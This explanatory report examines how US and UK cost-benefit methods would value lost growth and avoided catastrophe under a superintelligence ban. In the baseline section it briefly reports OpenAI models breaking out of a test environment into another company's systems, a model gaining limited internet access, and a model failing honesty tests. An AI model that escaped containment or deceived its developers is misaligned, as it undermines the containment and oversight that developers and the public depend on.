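# Valuing speculative gains from transformative AI in government cost-benefit analysis of a superintelligence ban

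## How governments weigh the costs and benefits of a rule

A regulatory impact assessment is a government's written estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Most assessments use cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts list what the rule would change, put money values on as many of the changes as they can, and compare the gains with the losses. Federal agencies in the United States follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Departments in the United Kingdom follow the Green Book, guidance from HM Treasury, the finance ministry.

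A superintelligence ban would make it illegal to develop AI systems that surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while still allowing other AI. It would be an unusual subject for cost-benefit analysis because its largest cost would be the loss of economic growth that might never have come anyway, and its largest benefit would be a lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Government economists routinely estimate losses like those AI companies would face early on, so an appraisal could look precise and still leave out nearly everything people disagree about.

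### The steps of an assessment

Suppose that table saws seriously injure 500 workers a year in some country, and that its labour ministry is thinking of making blade guards compulsory. (The figures in this example are imaginary.)

The ministry's analysts first ask why workshops do not already fit guards. One plausible answer is that the owner pays for the guard but the worker suffers the injury. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides, and they class it as a market failure. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) notes that under the 2003 version of the circular, a US agency should discuss the market failure that justifies its rule. Advocates of a superintelligence ban can make a similar argument, since a developer that caused a global catastrophe would bear only a small fraction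 of the loss.

Analysts next set the baseline, their best estimate of what would happen without the rule, and measure costs and benefits as differences from it. Here the baseline is 500 injuries a year for five years, by which time workshops will have replaced their old saws with models that have a built-in guard. If a third of the workshops were going to fit guards anyway, the analysts would have to subtract roughly a third of both the cost and the benefit.

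The ministry then lists its options. Compulsory guards would cost £40 million to fit and £2 million a year to inspect, and would prevent 300 injuries a year. Warning labels would cost £3 million once and prevent 40 injuries a year. The ministry values each prevented injury at £40,000, which covers treatment, lost wages and what people would pay to avoid the harm. Guards would therefore bring benefits of £12 million a year, and labels £1.6 million.

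Those benefits arrive over five years, and a pound in year five counts for less than a pound now. Analysts convert each amount to its present value, what it is worth today, by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the amount arrives. UK departments use a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a proposal, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026). At that rate, the £12 million in year five is worth about £10.1 million today.

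Two summary figures come out at the end. With B and C for the benefits and costs of each year:

Net present value = sum over all years of (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

Benefit-cost ratio = present value of benefits / present value of costs

The last step is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change the uncertain inputs and recalculate. The table gives the main results for the saws together with two such tests.

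| Case | Present value of costs | Present value of benefits | Net present value | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | £49.0m | £54.2m | £5.2m | 1.11 |
| Labels | £3.0m | £7.2m | £4.2m | 2.41 |
| Guards, preventing 240 injuries a year | £49.0m | £43.3m | −£5.7m | 0.88 |
| Guards, discount rate of 7% | £48.2m | £49.2m | £1.0m | 1.02 |

Labels have a much higher ratio, but guards have a higher net present value. If the ministry can choose only one, guards would leave the country about £1 million better off than labels. The ratio is more useful when a fixed budget has to cover many projects, because it measures the return on each pound. However, it also depends on how the analyst classifies each item. Subtracting the inspection fees from the benefits, instead of adding them to the costs, raises the ratio for guards from the table's 1.11 to 1.13 but leaves the net present value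 unchanged. The difference is small for saws, but an appraiser of a superintelligence ban could count a medical advance that the ban delays either as a cost or as a deduction from the benefits, and with sums that large, the choice could change the ratio greatly.

The case for guards is also fragile, because the rule's costs would exceed its benefits if guards prevented a fifth fewer injuries than the ministry expects. The analysts can instead calculate how many injuries the guards would have to prevent to cover their costs, which is about 272 a year. This is called break-even analysis, and it is often the fallback when nobody can estimate a benefit directly.

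### The United States

In the United States, the requirement to weigh costs and benefits comes more from presidents than from Congress. Ronald Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 not to regulate unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs (McCabe (2026), in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs federal rulemaking. Under its softer test, the benefits must "justify" the costs, and agencies must consider effects that are hard to quantify as well as those they can put numbers on.

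The softer test allows a rule whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits, as long as the agency gives reasons. The Department of Transportation wrote this into its procedures in April 2026. Its staff must explain why a rule's benefits outweigh its costs or why the rule is warranted even if they don't, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Staff may also skip the analysis if they can show that the safety need makes it unwarranted. An agency in charge of a superintelligence ban would probably want both exceptions.

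The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within OMB, reviews each significant draft rule and the agency's analysis of it. The agency submits both before proposing the rule and again before making it final, and OIRA can return the draft for more work. "Economically significant" rules require the most demanding analysis. The definition of these rules that accompanies OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) includes those that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that materially harm a sector, jobs, competition or other listed interests.

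Circular A-4 tells agencies how to do that analysis. OMB issued it on 17 September 2003, largely to formalise guidance it had already published. Graham (2004), then head of OIRA, announced in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that it applied to economically significant proposed rules from the start of 2004 and to final ones a year later. The text then went unchanged for twenty years. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14094 prompted a revision, and OMB released a draft on 6 April 2023 (Hay and Xie, 2023, *Circular A-4*). It issued the final version on 9 November.

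Several of the changes would have mattered for a superintelligence ban. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists a default discount rate of 2%, support for giving extra weight to the gains and losses of poorer people, and a global view of which effects to count. The 2003 version directs analysts to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. This difference matters far more for a worldwide catastrophe than for most rules. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis that followed the 2003 version would leave about 96% of the lives at stake out of its main total, along with growth in other countries.

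Cordes, an economist and one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, had reservations about the revision. He thought a weighted total would mix the question of whether a rule is efficient with the question of whether it is fair, and he wanted agencies to show the unweighted result first. He also argued that Americans appear willing to pay something for benefits to foreigners, but less than for the same benefits at home, and that agencies should therefore treat the full global figure as an upper bound and report a range below it.

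The 2023 version lasted a little over a year. On 31 January 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192 (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). Section 6(b) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and all its appendices and to reinstate the 2003 version. OMB does not appear to have issued a newer version since. In a February 2026 article, Cordes describes the 2003 text as current and judges that it "continues to provide useful guidance", though he would have liked parts of the revision to survive. But OMB's 2023 revision of a companion document on federal spending, Circular A-94, was still in force in 2025, when Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* noted how closely it resembled the revoked Circular A-4.

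Agencies can change what they count without any change to the Circular. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. It said the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). McCabe objects that officials now have no clear way to weigh health gains against industry's costs. No estimate of catastrophe from AI has evidence comparable to the decades of epidemiology behind the fine-particle estimates, so an agency that followed the EPA's reasoning would leave the main benefit of a superintelligence ban without a money value.

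Some critics doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits every kind of rule. In an essay excerpted in Speck (2026), *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that tax and transfer rules should be exempt because OIRA's analysis gives little useful guidance on them. No one has created a similar exemption for rules about catastrophic risk.

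### The United Kingdom

The Green Book has a wider scope than Circular A-4. It covers appraisal in general, which HM Treasury defines as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach a government objective, so it applies to new railways as well as new regulations. The Treasury sets the method, and the department proposing the policy writes the assessment. For larger regulatory measures, the Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts that dates from 2009, examines the department's evidence and publishes an opinion on whether it is fit for purpose. The committee takes no position on the policy itself.

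The current edition of the Green Book dates from February 2026. It followed a review that the Chancellor announced in January 2025 in response to years of complaints from regional leaders that the Green Book held back public investment outside London and the south-east. The new edition has fewer than 100 pages, making it over 40% shorter than the previous one, and gives less weight to the benefit-cost ratio. Officials should not reject a proposal because its ratio falls below a fixed number, and even a proposal with a ratio under one can be good value if the effects without a money value are large enough. HM Treasury adds that proposals with low ratios should face rigorous scrutiny.

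Officials should also use ratios only to compare options that serve the same objective. For example, a department could use them to compare a superintelligence ban with a licensing scheme or a short pause, since all three are meant to reduce the same risk. It should not use them to rank the ban against a hospital programme.

The review also found a weakness in how the Green Book handles what the Treasury calls transformational change. The Treasury had regional investment in mind, but the difficulty is general, because ordinary appraisal assumes that a policy leaves the rest of the economy roughly as it was. One response was an independent review of the discount rate by the economists Ben Groom and Mark Freeman, who recommended lowering the headline rate from 3.5% to 3.0%. In June 2026 the Treasury had not yet responded to them, and it promised further guidance on transformational change "in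 due course". A British official appraising a superintelligence ban that summer would have had little guidance on valuing the largest item in the analysis.

### When a superintelligence ban would need an assessment

The costs of a ban to businesses depend heavily on its form, which the best-known proposal leaves open. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement has no enforcement provisions and no end date. Other proposals are more specific. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years. A draft international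 agreement, released in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, would forbid training any AI model using more than 10^24 computing operations. That ceiling is below outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A prohibition on superintelligence alone would let companies keep selling and improving most of their current products, whereas a ceiling at that level would stop them from training successors to their current models.

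If Congress banned superintelligence by statute, nobody would have to prepare a Circular A-4 analysis of the act, because Executive Order 12866 binds agencies, not Congress. The Congressional Budget Office would estimate the bill's effect on federal spending and revenue. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, it would also say whether the direct cost to private firms exceeded a set threshold. These estimates normally hold total economic output fixed and put no value on avoiding a catastrophe. Members could therefore have an official figure for the bill's cost to AI companies but none for its two most important effects, the growth forgone and the catastrophe avoided.

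The Circular would apply later, when an agency wrote regulations to implement the act. These would specify which systems count as superintelligence, what developers must report and who inspects the data centres, and they would very likely exceed the $100 million threshold. Having an independent commission write the rules would no longer avoid OIRA review, because Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended that review to independent regulatory agencies in 2025. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out those agencies' duties.

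A poor result in that analysis would not by itself overturn the ban. Mondaq points out that the analysis is separate from what Congress has told an agency to consider, and that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. A statute ordering an agency to prohibit superintelligence would work in much the same way. The agency would publish its estimate of costs and benefits, but the estimate could affect only the choices Congress had left open, such as where to set a computing threshold or how often to inspect.

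Executive Order 12866 exempts regulations that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function, apart from procurement rules and rules on importing or exporting non-defence goods. This exemption might cover regulations to carry out an international agreement on AI, but it would not cover limits on exports of ordinary commercial chips. Executive Order 14192 has a similar exemption that extends to national and homeland security, but it frees a rule only from that order's cap on regulatory costs, and agencies must still analyse the rule under Executive Order 12866.

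In Britain the assessment would come earlier, before Parliament voted on a ban. A government bill that regulates business normally comes with an impact assessment from the sponsoring department, which estimates the bill's costs and benefits. Private members' bills often come without one.

No government appears to have published an impact assessment of a superintelligence ban. Departments and agencies write assessments for measures they plan to introduce, and proposals for a ban have so far come mainly from campaigners and researchers.

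## What a superintelligence ban is compared with

An appraisal of a superintelligence ban compares two forecasts:

Net benefit of the ban = value of the future with the ban − value of the future without it

The analysis compares the ban with a baseline, the future without the ban, so any error in the baseline carries over into the result. According to the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), government action looks more attractive than it should if officials overstate the risks of carrying on as usual, and less attractive than it should if they understate them.

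When OMB (2023) explained its revision of Circular A-4, it stressed that a baseline is a forecast, not a description of the present. The 2003 version accepts that analysts may sometimes reasonably expect the world without a rule to resemble the present. That would be a poor assumption for a superintelligence ban, because if the world stays as it is, nobody builds superintelligence. The ban would then give up no growth and prevent no catastrophe, and analysts would have only compliance costs to count.

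If Congress banned superintelligence, an American agency that took the statute as given would conclude that its own regulations had almost no effect, because the statute already forbade superintelligence. The 2003 Circular avoids this by having agencies compare the first regulation under a new statute with a world without the statute. OMB's 2023 version made an exception for parts of a rule over which the agency has essentially no discretion.

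### Gains that need superintelligence

It would be easy to charge a ban with everything AI might add to the economy. But other AI would stay legal, so the cost is smaller:

Growth forgone = gains from all AI without the ban − gains from legal AI with the ban

Suppose that all AI would add $10 trillion in present value, and that the AI still legal under a ban would add $7 trillion on its own. (These figures and those in later examples are imaginary.) The ban then costs $3 trillion, and an analyst who ignored legal AI would put the cost at $10 trillion, more than three times the correct figure. The ban could also change the $7 trillion. It would rise if investors moved their money from superintelligence into permitted products, and fall if they had been funding both kinds of research in the hope of reaching superintelligence.

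The gains and risks that an appraisal should count depend on which systems the law forbids. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the forbidden systems as those that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would also ban AI that only equals people. An appraiser would therefore also have to count the lost gains from human-level AI as a cost of the bill and the avoided risks as a benefit.

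Past restrictions on technologies give some reason to think that an economy can do without one technology. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on technologies that governments held back, uses nuclear power as its main example. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but regulation made new plants uneconomic and the share stayed at about 20%. The American economy probably grew more slowly as a result, but it kept growing because other industries kept innovating. The comparison is limited because utilities that could not build reactors could burn coal or gas, whereas nobody knows whether superintelligence would have a substitute.

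### Late gains and lost gains

A ban might permanently deprive people of the gains from superintelligence, or only delay them. Let V be the value of all those gains as of the year they begin, T the number of years until they would begin without a ban, D the number of years the ban delays them, and *r* the discount rate.

Cost if the gains never come = V / (1 + r)^T

Cost if the gains come D years late = V / (1 + r)^T × [1 − 1 / (1 + r)^D]

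The part in square brackets is the cost of the delay as a share of the cost of losing the gains permanently. The table gives this share for three delays.

| Delay | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 3.5% | Discount rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| 20 years | 33% | 50% | 74% |
| 50 years | 63% | 82% | 97% |

At the UK's standard discount rate of 3.5%, delaying the gains by ten years costs less than a third as much as losing them permanently, assuming they are just as large when they arrive.

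Analysts cannot choose a formula from the statute's end date alone, because a later legislature can repeal a permanent ban or extend a temporary one. They can account for this by estimating the probability of such a change. If a ten-year ban has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost at a 3.5% discount rate rises from 29% to 43% of the full loss. That chance may not be small, since most of the evidence in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* comes from technologies that stalled worldwide for about 50 years.

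Risk needs the same treatment as growth. If a ban postpones superintelligence by ten years and the odds of catastrophe are no better by then, it has postponed the catastrophe too. With one discount rate for everything, the bracket applies to both sides:

Net benefit = [1 − 1 / (1 + r)^D] × (expected loss from catastrophe − expected gains)

Both amounts in the round brackets are present values for the case without a ban. A longer delay changes the size of the net benefit but not its sign, unless people use the time to improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe. A supporter of the ban who counts growth as only delayed but catastrophe as permanently avoided is therefore assuming that those odds will improve greatly. An opponent who counts growth as permanently lost but catastrophe as only delayed is making the opposite mistake, because superintelligence that never arrives cannot cause a catastrophe.

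British officials discount effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, compared with 3.5% for other effects, so a ten-year postponement would reduce the present value of the growth by 29% but that of the lives saved by only 14%. The standard appraisal period for UK regulations is ten years, so a ten-year ban would look the same as a permanent one, because the calculation would exclude any growth or catastrophe that followed the ban. Officials can agree a longer period with the Treasury when a proposal has significant effects beyond 60 years.

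### What would happen anyway

AI developers would exercise some caution even without a ban. OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026. In July, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused one kind of training for two weeks (the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*). In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

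No ban was in force when these decisions were made, so their effects belong in the baseline. An appraisal of a ban should therefore count neither the risk they removed as a benefit nor the sales they lost as a cost. The Green Book calls such effects deadweight.

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if every developer had stopped for that long, the loss under the delay formula would be about 0.2% of the full value of superintelligence. The pauses matter more as evidence of how companies will behave later. OpenAI has said it is ready to slow down again if it cannot guarantee enough control, as Standart also reported. A forecaster who believes this should expect superintelligence to arrive later or more safely even without a ban, which reduces both the benefits a ban would forgo and the harms it would prevent.

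This example is limited evidence because it involves short pauses at one company, which decided for itself when to restart. OpenAI told two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

The delay a ban causes also depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Suppose a ban runs from 2027 to 2037 and developers would otherwise have built superintelligence in 2031. If legal research lets them finish all the preparatory work, they could build it as soon as the ban ends, a delay of six years. If the ban freezes the whole field, they would still have four years of work left in 2037, a delay of ten years. At a 3.5% discount rate, the cost is 19% of the full loss for the six-year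 delay and 29% for the ten-year delay. If superintelligence would not have arrived until 2040, a ban that let other research continue would cause no delay, though companies would still pay to comply.

Existing policy also belongs in the baseline. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Future policy is harder to account for. In 2023 OMB encouraged agencies to consider what governments were likely to do next, but critics replied that this would make baselines speculative and easier to manipulate. A British official would face this problem because there are bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the US (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A US ban would leave a British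 one with much less to achieve, but the American bill is unlikely to pass Congress, so the official should give it little weight.

### Development in other countries

A national ban might only move the work abroad. Take a country with leading AI companies. Superintelligence would bring it expected gains worth 100 and an expected loss from catastrophe worth 120. If the ban stops development everywhere, the country is better off by 20. If development moves abroad, the risk stays the same, but the country can still import some of the gains, say 60, in the form of medicines, machines and cheaper goods. The ban has then cost it 40. Let *m* be the probability that development moves:

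Expected net benefit = (1 − m) × 20 − m × 40 = 20 − 60m

The ban's benefits exceed its costs only if *m* is below one third. If the country could import nothing, the threshold would fall to one sixth. The terms of the law affect how much it could import. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit deploying superintelligence as well as developing it, so Americans might buy a drug that a foreign system had designed, but could not legally run the system themselves. The ban's net benefit would be lower than the formula suggests if foreign developers took less care, and higher if the move delayed them by several years.

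*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives reasons to expect a low value of *m*. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears in another country. Countries more often copy a technology that already exists. About ten have nuclear weapons, but by the essay's count only two developed them independently. Advanced AI also depends on hardware that only a handful of companies can make. Other evidence suggests a higher *m*. Researchers can work on AI remotely and send a finished system anywhere as software, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them. The evidence about clusters also has little bearing on a rival that already has one, as China does.

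Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. An appraiser should not assume that these efforts would succeed. In 2023, OMB advised judging foreign governments' likely actions by the same standard of evidence as the actions of American states, whether or not those governments have signed a binding agreement.

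### Whose costs and benefits count

The 2003 Circular keeps effects on foreigners out of the main analysis. The 2023 version let agencies include them in some cases, such as when doing so might persuade other countries to regulate the same harm. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that agencies that did so generally had to add a separate estimate for Americans. The UK government limits appraisals to UK residents, though officials may sometimes include people abroad, such as service personnel, and they count effects on recipient countries when they appraise foreign aid.

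Counting only one country's costs and benefits reduces both the growth forgone and the risk avoided. If both fall in the same proportion and compliance costs are negligible, a ban that passes a cost-benefit test for the world also passes it for the country. The result can change if the proportions differ or if one country bears all the compliance costs. The table shows a US ban that would stop superintelligence worldwide. It assigns Americans a quarter of the forgone growth because they produce roughly a quarter of world output.

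| Scope | Growth forgone | Compliance costs | Value of lower risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100 | 6 | 120 | 14 |
| United States, with a quarter of the risk benefit | 25 | 6 | 30 | −1 |
| United States, with 4% of the risk benefit | 25 | 6 | 4.8 | −26.2 |

The right American row depends on how the analyst arrived at 120 for the world. If the figure reflects what people in each country would pay for safety, richer countries account for more of it, and the American share is probably close to a quarter. If the analyst valued every life equally, the American share is 4%, in line with population. Some commenters urged OMB to use such shares to approximate domestic effects, but OMB replied that this approximation would not always be reasonably accurate.

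Counting only the effects on one's own country can also favour a ban. A country with no leading AI companies might expect few of the profits from superintelligence but would face the same danger as everyone else, so it could gain from a worldwide ban even if the ban did the world as a whole more harm than good.

The usual argument for counting only domestic effects is that a government answers to its own citizens, who pay for its rules. Some commenters told OMB that foreigners bear almost none of the cost of American regulation. OMB disagreed, noting that foreigners own shares in American companies and that production crosses borders. Foreigners would clearly bear some of the cost of a superintelligence ban, since the growth it prevented would have reached far beyond the United States. An analyst who counts lives worldwide must therefore also count lost growth worldwide.

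The main argument for global scope is that countries can all end up worse off if each counts only its own benefits. In a simple example, four countries have their own AI developers, and a ban in any one of them costs that country 25 and lowers the risk by an amount worth 10 to each of the four. A country acting alone has a net loss of 15, so under domestic scope none acts. If all four ban development, each bears a cost of 25 and receives benefits worth 40, for a net gain of 15. Economists who supported the 2023 revision argued that a country which counts global effects can lead others to cooperate in this way. Business groups answered that the others may benefit from the lower risk and keep building. OMB did not say which response is more common, and left agencies to judge it case by case.

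## Estimating the growth a ban would forgo

To value forgone growth, an analyst has to estimate how much higher national income would be each year with superintelligence than with only the AI a ban would allow. The analyst then has to estimate how much that extra income would improve people's lives and how likely it is.

The growth rate matters a great deal because growth compounds. The table shows how much higher income would be after 25 years if superintelligence raised annual growth above 2%, the rate assumed with legal AI alone.

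| Growth without a ban | Income after 25 years, compared with legal AI alone |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 1.02 times |
| 3% a year | 1.28 times |
| 10% a year | 6.6 times |
| 30% a year | 430 times |

Serious estimates of AI's effect cover this whole range. The bottom row is the usual threshold for explosive growth.

### Adding up the tasks

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He treats the economy as a large collection of tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

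Productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 13% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Using existing studies of which tasks AI can help with and how much it saves, the working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. The measure is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The corresponding rise in gross domestic product (GDP) is 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

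Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade, more than ten times his figure.

Neither number helps much in estimating the cost of a superintelligence ban, because both cover the next decade's gains from AI that makes existing tasks cheaper, and most of that AI would stay legal. These gains therefore cannot be counted as a cost of the ban, and Acemoglu's low figure does not prove that a ban would cost little.

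### Weak links

A superintelligence might do far more than cut the cost of a few tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) modelled AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. They found that the tasks left to people can hold back the whole economy. Economists call these tasks weak links or bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for how much they matter. Let *s* be the share of the economy's costs that goes on some group of tasks, and suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at all of them. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output rises only to a finite level:

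New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95% of costs) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive labour would make the economy only about a fifth larger. Computers offer some support for a low σ. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Firms use computing everywhere, yet it has become so cheap that its share of the economy has stayed below 5%.

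The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if the workers AI replaced did no other work. If their labour and the capital they used moved into the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would become 1 / (1 − σ), and the gain from automating cognitive work would rise from 19% to 78%. Few office workers could quickly retrain as electricians or nurses, so the actual gain would probably be between these figures, and nearer 19% at first.

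Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If automation continues at its historical pace, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

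An analyst could use the historical simulation for the economy with only legal AI and the computer simulation for the economy without a ban, though neither is a forecast of a ban's cost. The result would be fragile, partly because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers implied, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The computer simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while the American economy grew by 2.4% in 2025.

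### How growth could become explosive

In an ordinary economy, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less. Now suppose that AI and robots can do every task in production, including building more AI and robots. Output then rises in proportion to the stock of machines:

Growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

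Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, produces $0.40 a year per dollar of capital, and loses 5% of its capital each year to depreciation. Under these assumptions, full automation gives growth of 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate. With the other figures unchanged, growth would reach 30% only if each dollar of capital produced $1.75 a year.

Research could close that gap. If AI also does the research, part of each year's output pays for more AI researchers, who design machines that produce more per dollar. The growth rate then keeps rising, because a larger economy pays for still more research. If machines improved by 10% a year, it would take about 15 years to get from $0.40 to $1.75.

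In their review of growth models, first published in 2020, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Better designs are of limited use while factory output still depends on the number of human workers. New ideas also get harder to find. With the values Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research, research spending must grow by 3% for the stock of ideas to grow by 1%. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a million AI researchers are useful only if managers can divide the work into a million useful pieces. Its author still thinks an explosion would probably follow, but finds the usual evidence for one weaker than it looked.

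Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed a dozen arguments on both sides and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warned against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far beyond the data behind them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes the conditions in Tom Davidson's 2026 paper on automated AI research as demanding and calls the forecasts in this field "radically assumption-sensitive".

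The usual objection to explosive growth is that something will stay scarce. AI cannot create land or minerals, and laws and organisations change slowly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Customers may also prefer a human teacher or carer. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. The weak-links formula gives a rough estimate. If 5% of the economy could never be automated and σ were 0.5, output could still rise twentyfold, enough for 11 years of growth at 30%. If σ were 0.3, the rise would be smaller, enough for five years at that rate. A bottleneck can therefore rule out unlimited growth but still allow a boom larger than any in history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between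 the two groups to how much weak links limit growth.

An appraiser could check economic data for early signs of accelerating growth. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching singularity, the point at which growth accelerates without limit, and concluded that one was not near. More recent figures are mixed. The share of American business income that goes to capital instead of labour rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as would be expected if machines were replacing people. But income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no lasting acceleration.

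The absence of signs of explosive growth is weak evidence against a distant explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for stagnation look the same for 75 years. The absence of signs is better evidence against a fast explosion, since growth near 6% in 2030 would be hard to miss.

### What forecasters expect

Another way to estimate growth is to survey people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

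The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI progresses very rapidly and surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Of the survey's scenarios, this is the closest to what a ban would forbid. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the forecast for this scenario as annual growth of 3.5% by 2050. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They gave a moderate scenario 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

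If growth averaged 3.5% for 25 years instead of 2.5%, income would end up 27% higher. Losing that gain would be a very large cost for a regulation, but it is tiny compared with the gains in the explosive scenarios. The economists in the survey accepted extremely capable AI as a premise and still predicted growth that the United States has often had before. Either they expect weak links to limit growth, or they did not fully believe the premise. Only the first would give an appraiser a reason to trust the 3.5%.

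### From output to welfare

An extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a forecast of income overstates how much better off people would be. Economists usually allow for this with a constant-elasticity utility function, where *c* is a person's yearly consumption (which the examples here treat as equal to income) and μ is the elasticity of marginal utility:

u(c) = c^(1 − μ) / (1 − μ), or ln c when μ = 1

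With this function, the value of one more pound is proportional to 1 / c^μ. If a person's income doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much to them when μ is 1, and a quarter as much when μ is 2.

The next table applies the function to much larger gains. It measures them in years of present income, valued at what an extra pound is worth to people today. An analyst who ignored diminishing value would use the column for μ = 0.

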